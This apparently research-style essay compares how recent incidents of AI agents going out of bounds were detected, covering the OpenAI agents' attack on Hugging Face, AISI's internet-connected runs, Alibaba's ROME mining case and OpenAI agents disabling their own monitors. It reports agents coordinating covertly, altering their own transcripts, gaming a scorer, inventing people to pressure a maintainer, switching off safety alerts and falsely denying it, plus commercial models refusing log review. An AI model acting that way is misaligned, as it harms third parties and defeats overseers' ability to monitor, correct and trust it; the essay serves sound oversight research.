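OpenAI already used monitors to check chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. The monitors did not run on these tests, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges, so their accuracy made no difference.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first leaked secrets, the page would have come at least nine days before the 19 July alert.

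The company made this estimate itself, with hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents' reasoning was often explicit. One agent that discovered the package server's new use called it "a covert mailbox among agents", which a monitor could understand with little interpretation.

There were also many agents to catch. METR found that 53 had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message, more than two days before the secrets leaked. A monitor with only a 5% chance of catching each agent would have flagged at least one about 93% of the time, if its misses were independent.

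False alarms would have been less of a problem than when searching for one rare attempt. Suppose OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, of which 1,200 used the board. A monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 960 of those 1,200 agents and 188 of the rest, so about five in six flags would be correct.

However, the 1% may be optimistic for a hacking test, where well-behaved agents also reason about how to break into things. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with its estimate. It also says it used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old transcripts, but doesn't say whether the system in the estimate includes those improvements. If it does, the monitor was improved using some knowledge of the behaviour it was judged on. METR did not check the claim because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation.

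Paging responders also helps only if they act. If they had made the same judgement as they did on 27 June, an extra day's warning might have changed nothing. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, an extra day would probably have been more than enough.

### The cost of finding out afterwards

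METR's investigators worked from a copy of the message board, in which about 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and from the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated from this sample that about 10% of the activity was missing.

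The investigators' findings depended considerably on which transcripts they received. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 that matched a simple search for the board's location. METR then learned that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. METR had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

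Model usage cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. Reviewing 20,000 agents at that price would cost about $6 million, which a company could afford after a serious incident but not routinely. Interpreting the transcripts limited the review more than reading speed did. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed METR to process 400 million tokens a minute, so a single pass over all the transcripts would take about 16 minutes if they averaged five million tokens each. Working out what they meant took most of six days, with analysis agents whose summaries tended to be too charitable.

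Some agents altered parts of their own records. METR ran a classifier over all the transcripts, and it flagged 96, or about 7%. The classifier missed several cases that METR had found in other ways, including alterations by the agent that started the main board, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

An investigator can use known cases to correct such a count. If METR had known of ten altered transcripts beforehand and the sweep had found seven of them, the estimated total would be 96 divided by 0.7, or about 137. This assumes the known cases are as easy to find as the unknown ones, which is doubtful because people tend to find the obvious ones first.

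The two investigations differ on how much the alterations mattered. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, although all were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack itself, from the outside. Its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from logs on a sandbox the agents had used and matched them with its own records. The company says AI agents did in hours what would normally take days.

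Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to review the logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. METR had the same problem until OpenAI turned off the filters for its investigators. Organisations that expect to review this kind of transcript should arrange access to a suitable model in advance.

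Hugging Face could see from its logs what the attackers had done but not which model was behind them, and the logs gave little evidence of motive. The agents' transcripts showed that they mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks, and that many kept going because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the answers most of the agents had already worked out would have passed.

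OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. So besides fixing its network, the company needed to give agents a safe way to abandon impossible tasks.

### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI had its own incident later that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents used the connection AISI had given them, so this was not a sandbox escape.

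Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from a single line of activity, so the per-run rates poorly predict how often either model would do this elsewhere. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

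The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Transcript review came next and took hours to days. AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading of the full set of runs, which raised the count from one run, the one with the malicious code, to ten. The review also showed that one agent had posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents had found and reused the accounts it left behind.

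AISI still can't tell from the transcripts when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, or how strongly it believed that the people it was deceiving were part of a simulation.

AISI was somewhat lucky with its first alarm. The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. If it hadn't needed Tor, its traffic would have been ordinary visits to a site it was allowed to use. AISI had no monitor built to watch the runs in real time. It says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now adding one.

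### A firewall alarm during training

The Alibaba case is older. It appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a December paper on training an agent model called ROME, and reached the news the following March with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

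The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone there access the server. Its instructions did not call for this or for mining.

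The paper describes the behaviour as going outside the intended sandbox. It does not mention copying weights, how long the behaviour lasted before the first alert, or how long the team took to trace it to the agent.

A comment in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agent may instead have installed a malicious software package. An outside attacker would have good use for a way back into the server, which an agent already working there would hardly need. The paper's evidence doesn't rule out a malicious package, because installing one would also lead to suspicious traffic. The full transcript of one episode might settle the question by showing whether the agent itself wrote the commands for the connection and the mining.

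### Cases with less public detail

The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* reports that the Hugging Face disclosure prompted other organisations to check their own tests. Anthropic then reported three cases, among thousands of tests, in which Claude had obtained internet access. ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky* attributes these cases to a miscommunication that accidentally gave the models access, not to a technical break-out.

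Transcript review did detect the problem here, but it caught the January incident, which Anthropic's first search had missed, about seven months late. Meta also disclosed that a configuration error in an outside test had given one of its systems internet access. The AZB does not say how Meta found out.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the two October episodes in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own oversight. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent repairing a testing system took an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

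Neither agent escaped from a test or copied itself. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is considering both overzealous obedience and a tendency to evade monitoring. Overzealous obedience fits the first episode fairly well. It doesn't explain the false denial in the second as easily, though the agent may have been mistaken about what it had changed.

The Korea Times doesn't report what exposed either episode. Once an agent has removed its monitor, the later part of its transcript may never be read, so something other than that monitor has to detect the removal. One simple check would be to compare the list of running agents with the list of transcripts reaching the monitor. This would also catch the software that OpenAI's agents launched with monitoring switched off, provided the first list came from a system the agents couldn't change.

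### Network alarms and transcript review

A network alarm doesn't depend on what an agent writes or on anybody having predicted the behaviour. Alibaba's firewall, for example, wasn't set up to detect a misbehaving AI. Network alarms also work when a company has forgotten to monitor a whole category of work, and they suit weight theft especially well because the files are large.

A network alarm goes off only after the agent has caused unusual traffic, and by then the agent may already have done harm. It is also little use against an agent that stays within permitted routes, as a rogue deployment inside the company might. People also usually think of an ordinary explanation first. Staff at Alibaba suspected an intruder or a misconfiguration, and staff at OpenAI thought a test was behaving a little oddly.

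Transcripts show which agent caused the traffic and what it was trying to do. Responders might have avoided the delay on 27 June if they had received the agents' reasoning along with the network alert. It would make sense for a company to automatically review the transcripts from the machines involved after every serious network alarm.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what agents can do. In the Hugging Face case, at least, the more immediate problem was that OpenAI had monitors but was not using them on its riskiest tests.

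| Incident | First alarm | Delay | Role of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | AI review of Hugging Face's security logs; separately, a security tool at OpenAI | Up to two and a half days at Hugging Face; more than eight days at OpenAI | Explained motives and coordination afterwards |
| AISI, July | Traffic through Tor | About three days | Extended the count to ten runs |
| ROME, 2025 | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not published | Linked the traffic to the agent |
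| Anthropic's tests | A search of old transcripts | About seven months for the January incident | Raised the alarm |
| Meta's test | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's coding agents, October | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Qwen model at Cohere, October | The sandbox blocked the upload | None reported | Showed that the action contradicted the model's reasoning |

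These cases are not a random sample, because somebody had to notice each one and then make it public. They also aren't a fair comparison of network alarms and live monitors. Security systems detected the incidents first partly because apparently no live monitors were running. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the Hugging Face attack, AISI had no monitor built for its runs, and the ROME paper doesn't mention one.

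None of the seven cases in the table involved weight copying, but that is weak evidence too. Even if the cases were a random sample of agents going out of bounds, the result would be consistent with weight copying in up to about 35% of such incidents.

Replaying past transcripts could provide better evidence than waiting for more incidents. OpenAI could run the pre-July version of its monitor on every ExploitGym transcript from July, including those of agents that never found the message board. If it published the time of the first alert and the number of false alarms, outsiders could compare the company's estimate with a measurement.
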